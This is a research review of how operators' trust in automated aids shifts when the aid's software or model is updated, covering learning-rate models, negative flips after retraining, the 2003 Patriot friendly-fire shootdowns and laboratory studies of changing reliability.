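# Operator trust when a fielded AI aid is updated, retrained or replaced

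## How operators learn to trust an aid, and what an update changes

An automated aid recommends, classifies or warns while a person, the operator, makes the decision or can at least intervene. For example, an air defence crew watches a display on which software labels each track as friend or foe, a doctor reads a predicted risk beside a patient's record, and a driver supervises a car that steers itself. Operators learn through use when they can accept the aid's output and when they should check it. This knowledge applies to one version of the aid, meaning the aid as it behaves between one change and the next. An update, which is any change to the software or model of an aid already in service, can suddenly make some of that knowledge false, even if the screen looks the same.

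### Trust and reliance

Research on operator trust leans heavily on Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as accepting a recommendation without checking it. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because engaging it takes too long. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of which recommendations operators accepted and which they checked.

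Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the automation's capability, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

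One overall level of trust is rarely enough, because most aids are better at some things than at others. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that differs between a system's functions and modes, and temporal specificity for trust that adjusts as the system's capability changes. Operators need both when an aid is updated, because the update changes the aid at a single moment and usually by different amounts for different inputs.

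### How often, and on which inputs

An operator has two separate things to learn about an aid: how often it is right, and on which inputs.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, studied how people learn the overall rate. They reanalysed experiments in which 240 students classified vessels on a maritime display with an automated adviser. After each vessel the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next classification would be right. The simplest learning rule that fitted reasonably well was this:

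new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. A variant that fitted better in seven of the eight experimental conditions assumes that a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate, and uses the slow one unless the gap between them grows too large. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the gap that triggered a switch was 0.31. An operator with those values might start out believing that the aid is right 90% of the time. After one error, the slow estimate falls to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is just too small to trigger a switch, so the operator's judgement hardly moves. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 85% and 38%, and the operator's judgement drops to 38%. Judgements in the experiments did follow the true reliability,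 but with a lag and with heavy weight on the latest outcome. People also differed a good deal, and a model with no learning fitted best for a sizeable minority.

A single accuracy percentage doesn't show where an aid's errors occur. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term error boundary for the line between the inputs an aid gets right and those it gets wrong. An operator's mental model, the set of working beliefs about what the aid does and where it fails, includes an estimate of that boundary. Where the estimate is wrong, the operator either accepts wrong advice or rejects correct advice.

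In their experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the aid's recommendation or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice paid 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. If the aid is right 80% of the time, accepting everything earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, so to profit, a player must know which objects to check, not just how accurate the aid is overall.

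Players gradually learned when the aid failed. One player faced an aid that failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only after further mistakes concluded that colour did not matter. On average, players scored better when a short rule could describe the errors, and when the aid failed every time the rule applied and never otherwise. The results probably overstate somewhat how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying.

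### What each kind of update can move

How much of this knowledge survives an update depends on what the developer changed.

A bug fix repairs a fault in ordinary program code. If a routine misplaces every target south of the equator, the repair changes the output for those targets. Repairs sometimes break something else, but a developer can trace which other functions use the routine and start looking for side effects there.

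A threshold change takes only one sentence to explain to operators, because it affects only cases that score between the old and new thresholds. Suppose an aid scores each image from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that it shows a vehicle, and flags every image above 50. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, the aid also flags images that score between 40 and 50. It then finds some vehicles that it used to miss and raises some extra false alarms.

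Retraining has no such limits. It fits the aid's model again on new or additional data, and it can change the answer to any input. A neural network's answers all depend on a large shared set of numerical weights, rather than on a separate rule for each kind of image. Training adjusts these weights together to reduce the average error. Many settings of the weights give about the same average error but produce errors on different inputs.

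Replacing a model can produce new errors even when nobody intends any change. A new error, which machine learning papers also call a negative flip, is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, swapping one copy for the other produces new errors on 5.2% of all test images with no change in accuracy.

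The usual training objective does nothing to prevent this, because the penalty for each example depends on the correct label and the model's confidence, not on the previous version's answer (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*). The straightforward way to update a model is to train it on the old and new data together, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of new errors from that procedure.

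Teaching a model something new can also make it worse at what it already did well. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on half of a set of 1,000 categories, then trained a stronger network on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. The new network corrected the old one's errors on roughly 9.4% of the images but introduced new errors on 6.14%. They attribute the new errors to smaller margins, a margin being the gap between a model's score for the correct category and its score for the nearest rival. Margins shrink because more categories have to share the same space, and a slight shift of a boundary can then make a right answer wrong. In a smaller demonstration, adding a category for dogs interfered with the recognition of cats, a side effect that whoever requested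 the new category would have had no reason to warn anyone about.

Replacement puts a different model, often from another supplier, behind the same screen and task, and the two models may have nothing else in common. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested a mild form of replacement by keeping the instructions fixed and exchanging one language model for a later release from the same family. The task was to grade how well a text passage answers a search query. Moving from version 3.1 to 3.5 of Google's Gemini Flash Lite improved agreement with human graders, yet 5.7% of the judgements that the older model had got right became wrong. With OpenAI's small models, the result depended on the instructions. Going from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement on one test collection from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions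 and raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Whether a newer model is an improvement can therefore depend on the instructions that the surrounding software gives it. A change of supplier would presumably cause more disruption than these exchanges within a family did.

After an update, new errors may not be confined to the hard cases, where an operator might expect them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of fairly small language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The old model's low confidence explained only part of the new errors, and a smaller part on harder tasks. One older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Several measures of how far the two versions diverged gave some warning,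 but none worked best across all tasks and updates. Computing them also requires access to the models' internals, which an operator does not have.

### A better aid and a worse team

A hypothetical example shows how these shifts can affect a person and an aid working together. An aid labels 1,000 images, 100 of night scenes and 900 of day scenes. Version 1 gets every night image wrong and every day image right. The operator has learned this, so they correct all the night images and accept the rest. The team therefore makes no errors, although the aid makes 100.

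Version 2 gets only 60 images wrong. Twenty of these are night images, so it has fixed 80 of the old errors. The other 40 are new errors on day images, which the operator no longer checks.

| | Version 1 | Version 2, same habits | Version 2, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors on 100 night images | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Aid's errors on 900 day images | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Images the operator checks | 100 | 100 | 0 |
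| Checks that correct nothing | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Errors left in the team's work | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The aid's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the team's has fallen from 100% to 96%. The operator has kept every habit that worked last week, but the update introduced 40 errors on images that nobody checks, so the team now makes those errors too. New errors on 4% of images are plausible, since Ricci and colleagues measured a higher rate for an update that lowered the error rate. The team's accuracy fell even though version 2 keeps 860 of the 900 answers that version 1 got right, a compatibility score of 96%.

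The same habits also lead the operator to keep checking 80 night images that version 2 now labels correctly. If each check takes thirty seconds, the operator spends forty minutes correcting nothing, and the benefit of the improvement is lost. The operator now overtrusts the aid by day and undertrusts it by night, but if asked about overall trust, could give an answer that averages the two and looks reasonable. Both errors are forms of trust carryover, in which an operator applies trust or distrust learned on one version to the next without new evidence. This is an old concern in military systems, and it is relevant to the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

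Experience may not correct the operator's trust, because the evidence that reaches the operator here is lopsided. An operator who checks the night images sees that the aid used to fail on all of them and now gets four in five right. The operator doesn't see the 40 new errors unless someone later in the process discovers them. An operator who learns only from these checks will correctly conclude that the aid has improved and may stop checking altogether, which would bring the team's errors to 60. Lee and See describe the general pattern as a closed loop in which people monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even while occasional faults occur.

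When automation acts instead of advising, operators who distrust it can lack evidence of how well it works. For example, an operator who has switched a pump controller to manual cannot see how the controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust in such systems did not recover fully after their reliability improved.

An operator who knew where the new errors were could do much better if those errors had something in common. If all 40 were on images of snow-covered ground, the operator could remove them by checking the snow scenes. If they were scattered among the 900 day images without any visible pattern, the operator would have to check all 900 to remove every error, and the aid would then be of little use.

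We know less about how often real operators fall into these traps than about the arithmetic. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that users often keep their trust when an update lowers performance, and that even simply being told of a change can help repair trust after failures. Much of the evidence comes from students and paid online workers who used an aid for minutes or hours, whereas a military crew may have used theirs for years. The remaining questions are what evidence there is on how operators' trust and checking respond when a familiar aid changes, and how those who change it can tell operators what is different so that they check where the errors now occur.

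## Patriot air defence: trust carried from one war and software version to the next

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Army fielded it in January 1984 and has upgraded it repeatedly since. A radar tracks objects in the sky, software classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile, and a small crew in a van follows the results on screen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews acted on two wrong classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. Their branch of the Army had learned to trust Patriot in an earlier war, when it ran older software.

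Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. He knows the history unusually well, but he has a stake in the argument because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automation.

### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

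Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the main contractor's engineers telling him that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded and more ambiguous airspace, where the software has many more chances to mistake one object for another.

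Hawley worked on studies during Patriot's development that supported the case against engaging aircraft in automatic mode. The software coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. At that point, the Army had a fairly accurate idea of where the aid was likely to fail.

From 1988, two new versions of Patriot added a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. These missiles arrive too fast for operators to work through each step of an engagement themselves. Semi-automatic mode did not provide enough automation for this task, so crews now had a reason to use the mode they had been avoiding.

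### Lessons from the Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, but later cut the figure to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (2003). Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warhead. A congressional study concluded that the best evidence supported between zero and four successes.

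Postol's explanation for the inflated count is that Scuds were inaccurate and often fell on empty ground, so a missed Scud could look like an intercepted one. Unlike the students in Strickland and colleagues' experiments, Patriot crews learning how far to trust the system did not see the correct answer each time, and the errors in what they did see tended to make it look more effective than it was.

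The war also produced some warnings. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification errors in automatic mode. Near the end of the war, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that a timing error made the computer's tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they wrongly assumed that crews would not run the computer for so long without restarting it.

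None of this much reduced the Army's confidence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an organisational culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." After 1991, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley spoke to developers and trainers about the need for caution with automatic mode, then made his case in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not change its approach.

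### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Crews again used the fully automatic mode against ballistic missiles, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents because he includes an incident in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

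The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the UK inquiry, reports that the criteria for this class were very broad. Developers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met the criteria.

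Other safeguards failed too. A Patriot battery can send a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted version of this check. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that might have identified the Tornado.

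The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had acted in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures. The Ministry of Defence noted that the crew's training had covered generic threats but had not focused on recognising false alarms. It also concluded that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds.

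In response, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to check again. About a week and a half after the first shootdown, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding writes that such "ghost tracks" can appear when several Patriot radars operate close together and follow the same aircraft.

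The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and a supposed missile was on the screen, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. With no ballistic missile to hit, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

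The standby order changed the procedure but not the software. It still had the effect of a poorly explained update, because it turned an instruction that sounded like preparation into an instruction to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant for launchers returning to ready. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, a judgement Hawley thought was made in hindsight.

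The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. US crews shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 targets they engaged. If there had been 200 enemy missiles to engage, the same two errors would have made up about 1% of engagements. How far a crew should trust a missile symbol therefore depends partly on how many real missiles are in the air, even when the software has not changed. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

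After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to seek permission, so Hawley thinks this order effectively took Patriot out of use. Within two weeks, the military had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly using it. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

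### Known faults that crews never learned about

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Earlier inquiries had examined the operators' actions in detail, so the team looked at how such errors had become likely in air defence units.

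Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that developers had not fully addressed these faults in software upgrades, and that operator training and combat procedures did not include information about them. So crews could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for classification errors, but never tested whether they could. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, adds that testing had identified the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

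The encrypted friend-or-foe system, which should have caught such errors, was also known to be weak. The Defense Science Board found that it performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

More training of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. Army investigators criticised Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Hawley adds that crews passed their evaluations by performing these drills well, so they and their commanders believed the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the crew. Hawley is careful not to blame the operators too much, because they did what their training and commanders encouraged.

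### Build 6 and its test

The Army calls a new software release for Patriot a post-deployment build. It developed Build 6 to correct many of the deficiencies found in 2003. The test of Build 6 also included a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters, meant to give a larger team a better view of the air battle before anyone fired.

One unit trained on the build from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley and his colleagues observed the preparations and saw the unit complete its training events without meeting its performance objectives. Standards were inadequate, feedback after exercises was poor, and the training did not focus enough on the air battle. The test ran from mid-2006 to early 2007. Friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq still occurred too often, as did conditions that can lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

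The Army's evaluators concluded that Build 6, an update intended to prevent friendly fire, demanded more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) agreed about some Patriot operations in its 2007 assessment, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, and found that the build had increased some operators' workload. Hawley inferred that, unless training changed, Patriot with Build 6 had become too complex for its operators to use effectively.

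Habits from the previous build, the new software and the poor training may all have contributed to the errors, and it is hard to tell from the test how much each mattered. Hawley warned that when testers are unsure how proficient their crews are, they cannot separate the system's faults from the crews'. Testers also rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results harder to interpret. A switchover test, which compares operators experienced on the old version with operators trained only on the new one, would have helped to isolate the effect of old habits.

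The Army was also better equipped to fix software than training. If a test revealed a fault in the equipment, the programme's managers had to produce a plan to correct it before release. The Army's independent evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. Hawley's team felt enormous pressure to support a conditional release of Build 6 on the promise that someone would fix the problems later.

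### Later builds

DOT&E assessed several later builds. DOT&E's *Patriot*, its review for fiscal year 2016, and its other annual reviews give the following picture.

| Build | Operational test | Main findings relevant to operators |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mid-2006 to early 2007 | Some operations required expertise above the training standard |
| 6.5 | Fiscal year 2010 | Training did not prepare operators for complex engagements |
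| 7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Better than Build 6.5 against some threats and worse against others; training still inadequate |
| 8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | In earlier development tests, friend-or-foe identification was worse than in Build 7, so the Army changed the software |

Build 7 is the clearest example here of an update that improved a military aid in some ways and worsened it in others. Operators who knew Build 6.5 well would have needed to know which threats Build 7 handled less well. DOT&E put those details in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the declines in performance included any of the new errors described in the previous section, or whether crews learned about them. With Build 8, developmental testing revealed a fault in friend-or-foe identification before the operational test began. The Army updated the software and planned to verify the fix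 in that test.

Some gaps in testing and training lasted for years. In 2016, 13 years after a crew mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the Army postponed a flight test against such a missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target. DOT&E recommended that future tests use units with a representative mix of soldiers' proficiency, since a test with unusually skilled crews could hide the difficulties ordinary crews would have with a new build. Its recommendation to improve operator training was still open in its fiscal year 2017 review. The test of Build 8 produced data that supported fielding it, but DOT&E put the detailed results in another classified report in April 2018.

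The Army made useful changes after 2003, including a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that this achieved what commanders had wanted from the standby order without its disadvantages. He was mildly surprised that such design changes kept creating new training needs, because they altered how crews used the system. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system was not always right, training included incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors taught operators how to question the system's classifications.

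Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred during operational tests of Patriot software upgrades. They were especially likely when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not seen or trained for. He did not give a count, so it is unclear whether the problem had become less common. Training had not become much longer, and operators still did not stay in their roles long enough to become truly proficient.

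Terrill (2026), in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*, has since reported an Army plan to merge air and missile defence roles into a new occupational specialty from 1 October 2026. The problem Hawley described depends on how long operators stay in a crew and what they practise when the software changes, so the merger alone will not solve it.

### How far this was trust carryover

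The Army's changing attitude to automatic mode looks very much like trust carryover. In 1984 its guidance warned units not to use the mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds, the Army trusted the mode much more broadly, and kept trusting it while spending $3 billion to improve the missiles and tracking technology. But shooting at Scuds gave little evidence of how well Patriot could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, and the close calls in 1991 suggested it could not always do so. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's trust lacked functional specificity, because success at one function raised its trust in another.

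Most of the operators in 2003 had probably never fired at a Scud, since twelve years separated the wars and many of the crews were inexperienced. They would have learned to trust Patriot from instructors and commanders. Replacing an operator removes that person's habits, but not a belief that the organisation teaches to each new arrival. Operators also cannot easily correct such a belief through experience if their drills never include the system's mistakes.

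The shootdowns also differ from the previous section's hypothetical example, in which an update introduced errors that an operator had no reason to expect. Tests had revealed Patriot's classification problems before the war, and neither Hawley nor Ding traces them to a particular upgrade. The 2003 cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when an organisation trusts an aid despite known faults than when an update creates new ones.

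Ding looks for earlier causes in how the military buys and develops software. Under the waterfall model, developers fix the requirements first, then design and build the system, and operators have little influence until the final tests. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding that his user tests had shown an early Patriot interface to be error-prone, but that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money on it. Ding argues that the same process left crews to cope with Patriot's identification problems. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially, because they had so little time to overrule the system and so little information to go on.

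This explains well why the faults remained in the software, and Hawley makes much the same criticism of military procurement. It is less convincing as a reason to think that better-prepared crews would have made little difference. The F/A-18 was shot down after someone gave an order without realising it would cause a launch, and clear knowledge of the operating mode could have prevented that. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not need to identify it. According to the Ministry of Defence, they would probably have avoided the shootdown by waiting, and a crew that knew about this type of false alarm would have had a reason to wait.

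## Laboratory aids whose reliability changed without notice

Patriot crews seldom learned the correct answer, and their training, enemy and software all changed between 1991 and 2003. Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by changing an aid's reliability at a chosen moment, without telling participants, and recording every judgement that follows.

### Keeping up with a changing aid

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed vessel classifications from three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and others at the University of Western Australia. For each vessel, students picked one of six types and rated their confidence, then accepted or rejected the aid's recommendation, and finally estimated its reliability. The aid's reliability changed as follows.

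| Experiment | Group | Aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 vessels) | High start | 90% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| | Low start | 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| 2 (160 vessels) | Constant | 75% throughout |
| | High start | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, switching every 40 vessels |
| | Low start | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, switching every 40 vessels |
| 3 (160 vessels) | Large, medium or small drop | 90% for 40 vessels, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% again |

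The students' estimates of the aid's reliability lagged behind its true reliability and, on average, never quite reached it. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, analysed the experiments with repeated switches and temporary drops in reliability. They found that students who had experienced a spell of low reliability gave lower estimates even after the aid had become reliable again.

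Students accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than themselves. Two operators who agree on an updated aid's reliability may therefore use it differently if one is more confident in their own ability. After a period of low reliability, the students' reliability estimates and their acceptance rates also matched less closely, so either one was less useful for predicting the other.

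### How many cases it takes to notice a drop

How quickly a person notices that an aid has become worse depends on how much weight they give to old experience. Two learners who have each seen an aid get 90 of 100 cases right may both put its reliability at 90%, but notice a later decline at different speeds because they give those cases different weight.

The first learner weights all past cases equally, so each new outcome changes its estimate less as the record grows. After 90 correct answers in 100 cases, one error lowers the estimate from 90% to 89.1% (90/101). After 1,000 cases with the same success rate, one error lowers it only to 89.9%.

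The second learner gives more weight to recent outcomes. It follows the simple learning rule that Strickland and colleagues tested, with a rate of 0.03. One error lowers an estimate of 90% by 2.7 points, no matter how long the record is, and an outcome from 23 cases ago counts about half as much as the latest one.

Suppose an update cuts the aid's reliability from 90% to 60%, and say a learner has noticed the drop when their estimate falls to 75%, halfway between the two. The averaging learner with 100 past cases needs another 100, because the aid is then right in about 90 of the old cases and 60 of the new ones, and (90 + 60)/200 = 75%. For the second learner, the gap between the estimate and the new reliability shrinks by 3% per case on average. It starts at 30 percentage points and falls below 15 after 23 cases, because 30 × 0.97²³ ≈ 14.9. The table gives the average number of cases each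 learner needs.

| Cases seen before the drop | Averages all experience | Learning rate 0.03 | Learning rate 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 23 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 23 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 2 |

The learner with a rate of 0.35 detects a change almost at once but raises many false alarms, because a single error takes its estimate below 75%, and an aid that is right 90% of the time errs about once every ten cases. Averaging all outcomes equally gives the best estimate for an aid that never changes, so giving recent outcomes more weight helps only when the aid might change.

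Strickland and colleagues tested an averaging model of learning, which assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, it was the best fit for no more than 9% in any group. This is encouraging because it suggests that a long good record need not stop people from noticing a sudden change.

Operators in service will probably learn more slowly than the students, who saw the correct answer after every vessel and had no other task. If an operator finds out the correct answer in only one case in ten, the 23 cases in the table become about 230. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people under heavy workload may stop tracking an aid's performance and fall back on their earlier judgement.

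Experience could slow learning too. No student classified more than 160 vessels. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts with far more practice may keep the same estimate of an aid's reliability until something seems seriously wrong, then revise it in one step. A model that works this way was already the best fit for 9% to 37% of the students with clear results, depending on the group. People may also miss small drops. In the group whose aid fell only from 90% to 70% and then recovered, a model with no learning was the best fit for 47%, though some of those students may not have been trying.

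### First impressions

The students in these experiments judged how often the aid was right. In experiments where people instead reported how much they trusted an aid, they adjusted much less.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analysed data from 80 online workers who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points after every 50 images, rising from 50% to 100% for half the participants and falling from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants knew the aid was not always accurate, but nobody told them about the changes or whether their answers were right.

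Every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Average trust stayed flat in both groups and did not differ between them. Yet participants' final answers became more accurate as the aid improved and less accurate as it got worse. Participants also became slightly more willing to switch to the improving aid's answer and slightly less willing to switch to the declining aid's. These two trends in willingness differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant alone.

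Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on an aid can change without any change in trust. But the participants may not have learned anything. A person who follows an aid at the same rate throughout will make more correct decisions as it improves, even without noticing the improvement. Even the change in switching could arise without learning. An aid that is always right disagrees with participants only when they are wrong, and those may be the images on which they were guessing and were happy to switch.

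Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design with another 80 online workers and showed the correct answer after every image. They expected this feedback to make trust follow reliability, but it did not. Participants who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group did, and neither group's trust changed reliably from block to block. By the last 50 images, the aid that had started perfect was no better than chance and the other group's aid never erred, yet the group that had started with the perfect aid still reported more trust.

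Accuracy again followed the aid's reliability, more closely in the group that had started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli attribute this to complacency, arguing that people who judge an aid to be good early on examine its later advice less critically. The pattern fits that explanation, but they did not measure reliance directly.

First impressions did not always have this effect. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar task but no feedback, in which trust fell whether the aid got worse or better. Trust in the improving aid may have fallen because it started at 50% accuracy, which provides no information on a two-way choice, and people may have given up on it. The same laboratory also tested an aid that started at 70%, and trust in it rose as it improved.

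Hutchinson's students adjusted and Holland and Neyedli's participants did not, although both groups saw every correct answer. The question each group answered probably explains part of the difference. Hutchinson's students were asked "What is the chance that the next answer will be right?", which calls for a prediction that the last few outcomes can inform. Holland and Neyedli's participants were given the statement "I can trust the automated system", which invites an overall verdict. The size of the changes also matters. Hutchinson's aid could fall by 40 percentage points at once, whereas Holland and Neyedli's went from five errors in 50 images to ten, which is much harder to spot. Hutchinson's question is the more useful one for monitoring operators after an update.

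### Trust that did not come back

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few bad answers did lasting damage to users' trust in an AI aid. Online participants saw a question, the aid's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, staked up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had invented premises, so participants had to rely on the stated confidence. Normally the aid was right 70% of the time, and its confidence tended to be higher when it was right.

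After ten normal questions, one group received five wrong answers in a row from the aid, each with a confidence of at least 70%. The remaining 45 questions were normal. This group staked an average of about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal questions. They correctly judged whether the aid was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group. After the bad answers, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the other group earned 5.2. Five correct answers given with low confidence also reduced stakes and earnings, but by less.

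Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single such error produced no statistically clear fall in stakes. Participants who saw nine correctly judged whether the aid was right 72% of the time up to the fortieth question and 84% of the time after it, but their average stake rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. They had largely relearned when to believe the aid but still staked little on that judgement. The stake measures trust in the aid only indirectly, because it reflects participants' confidence in their own verdict, including a verdict that the aid is wrong.

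*Interacting with fallible AI* describes a similar split. Its participants worked with an AI system before, during and after a run of errors. Once the errors stopped, their combined performance with the system and their self-reported reliance returned to their original levels, but their trust and distrust ratings did not recover. Operators might likewise resume using an aid after a developer repairs a bad update, but still report distrusting it.

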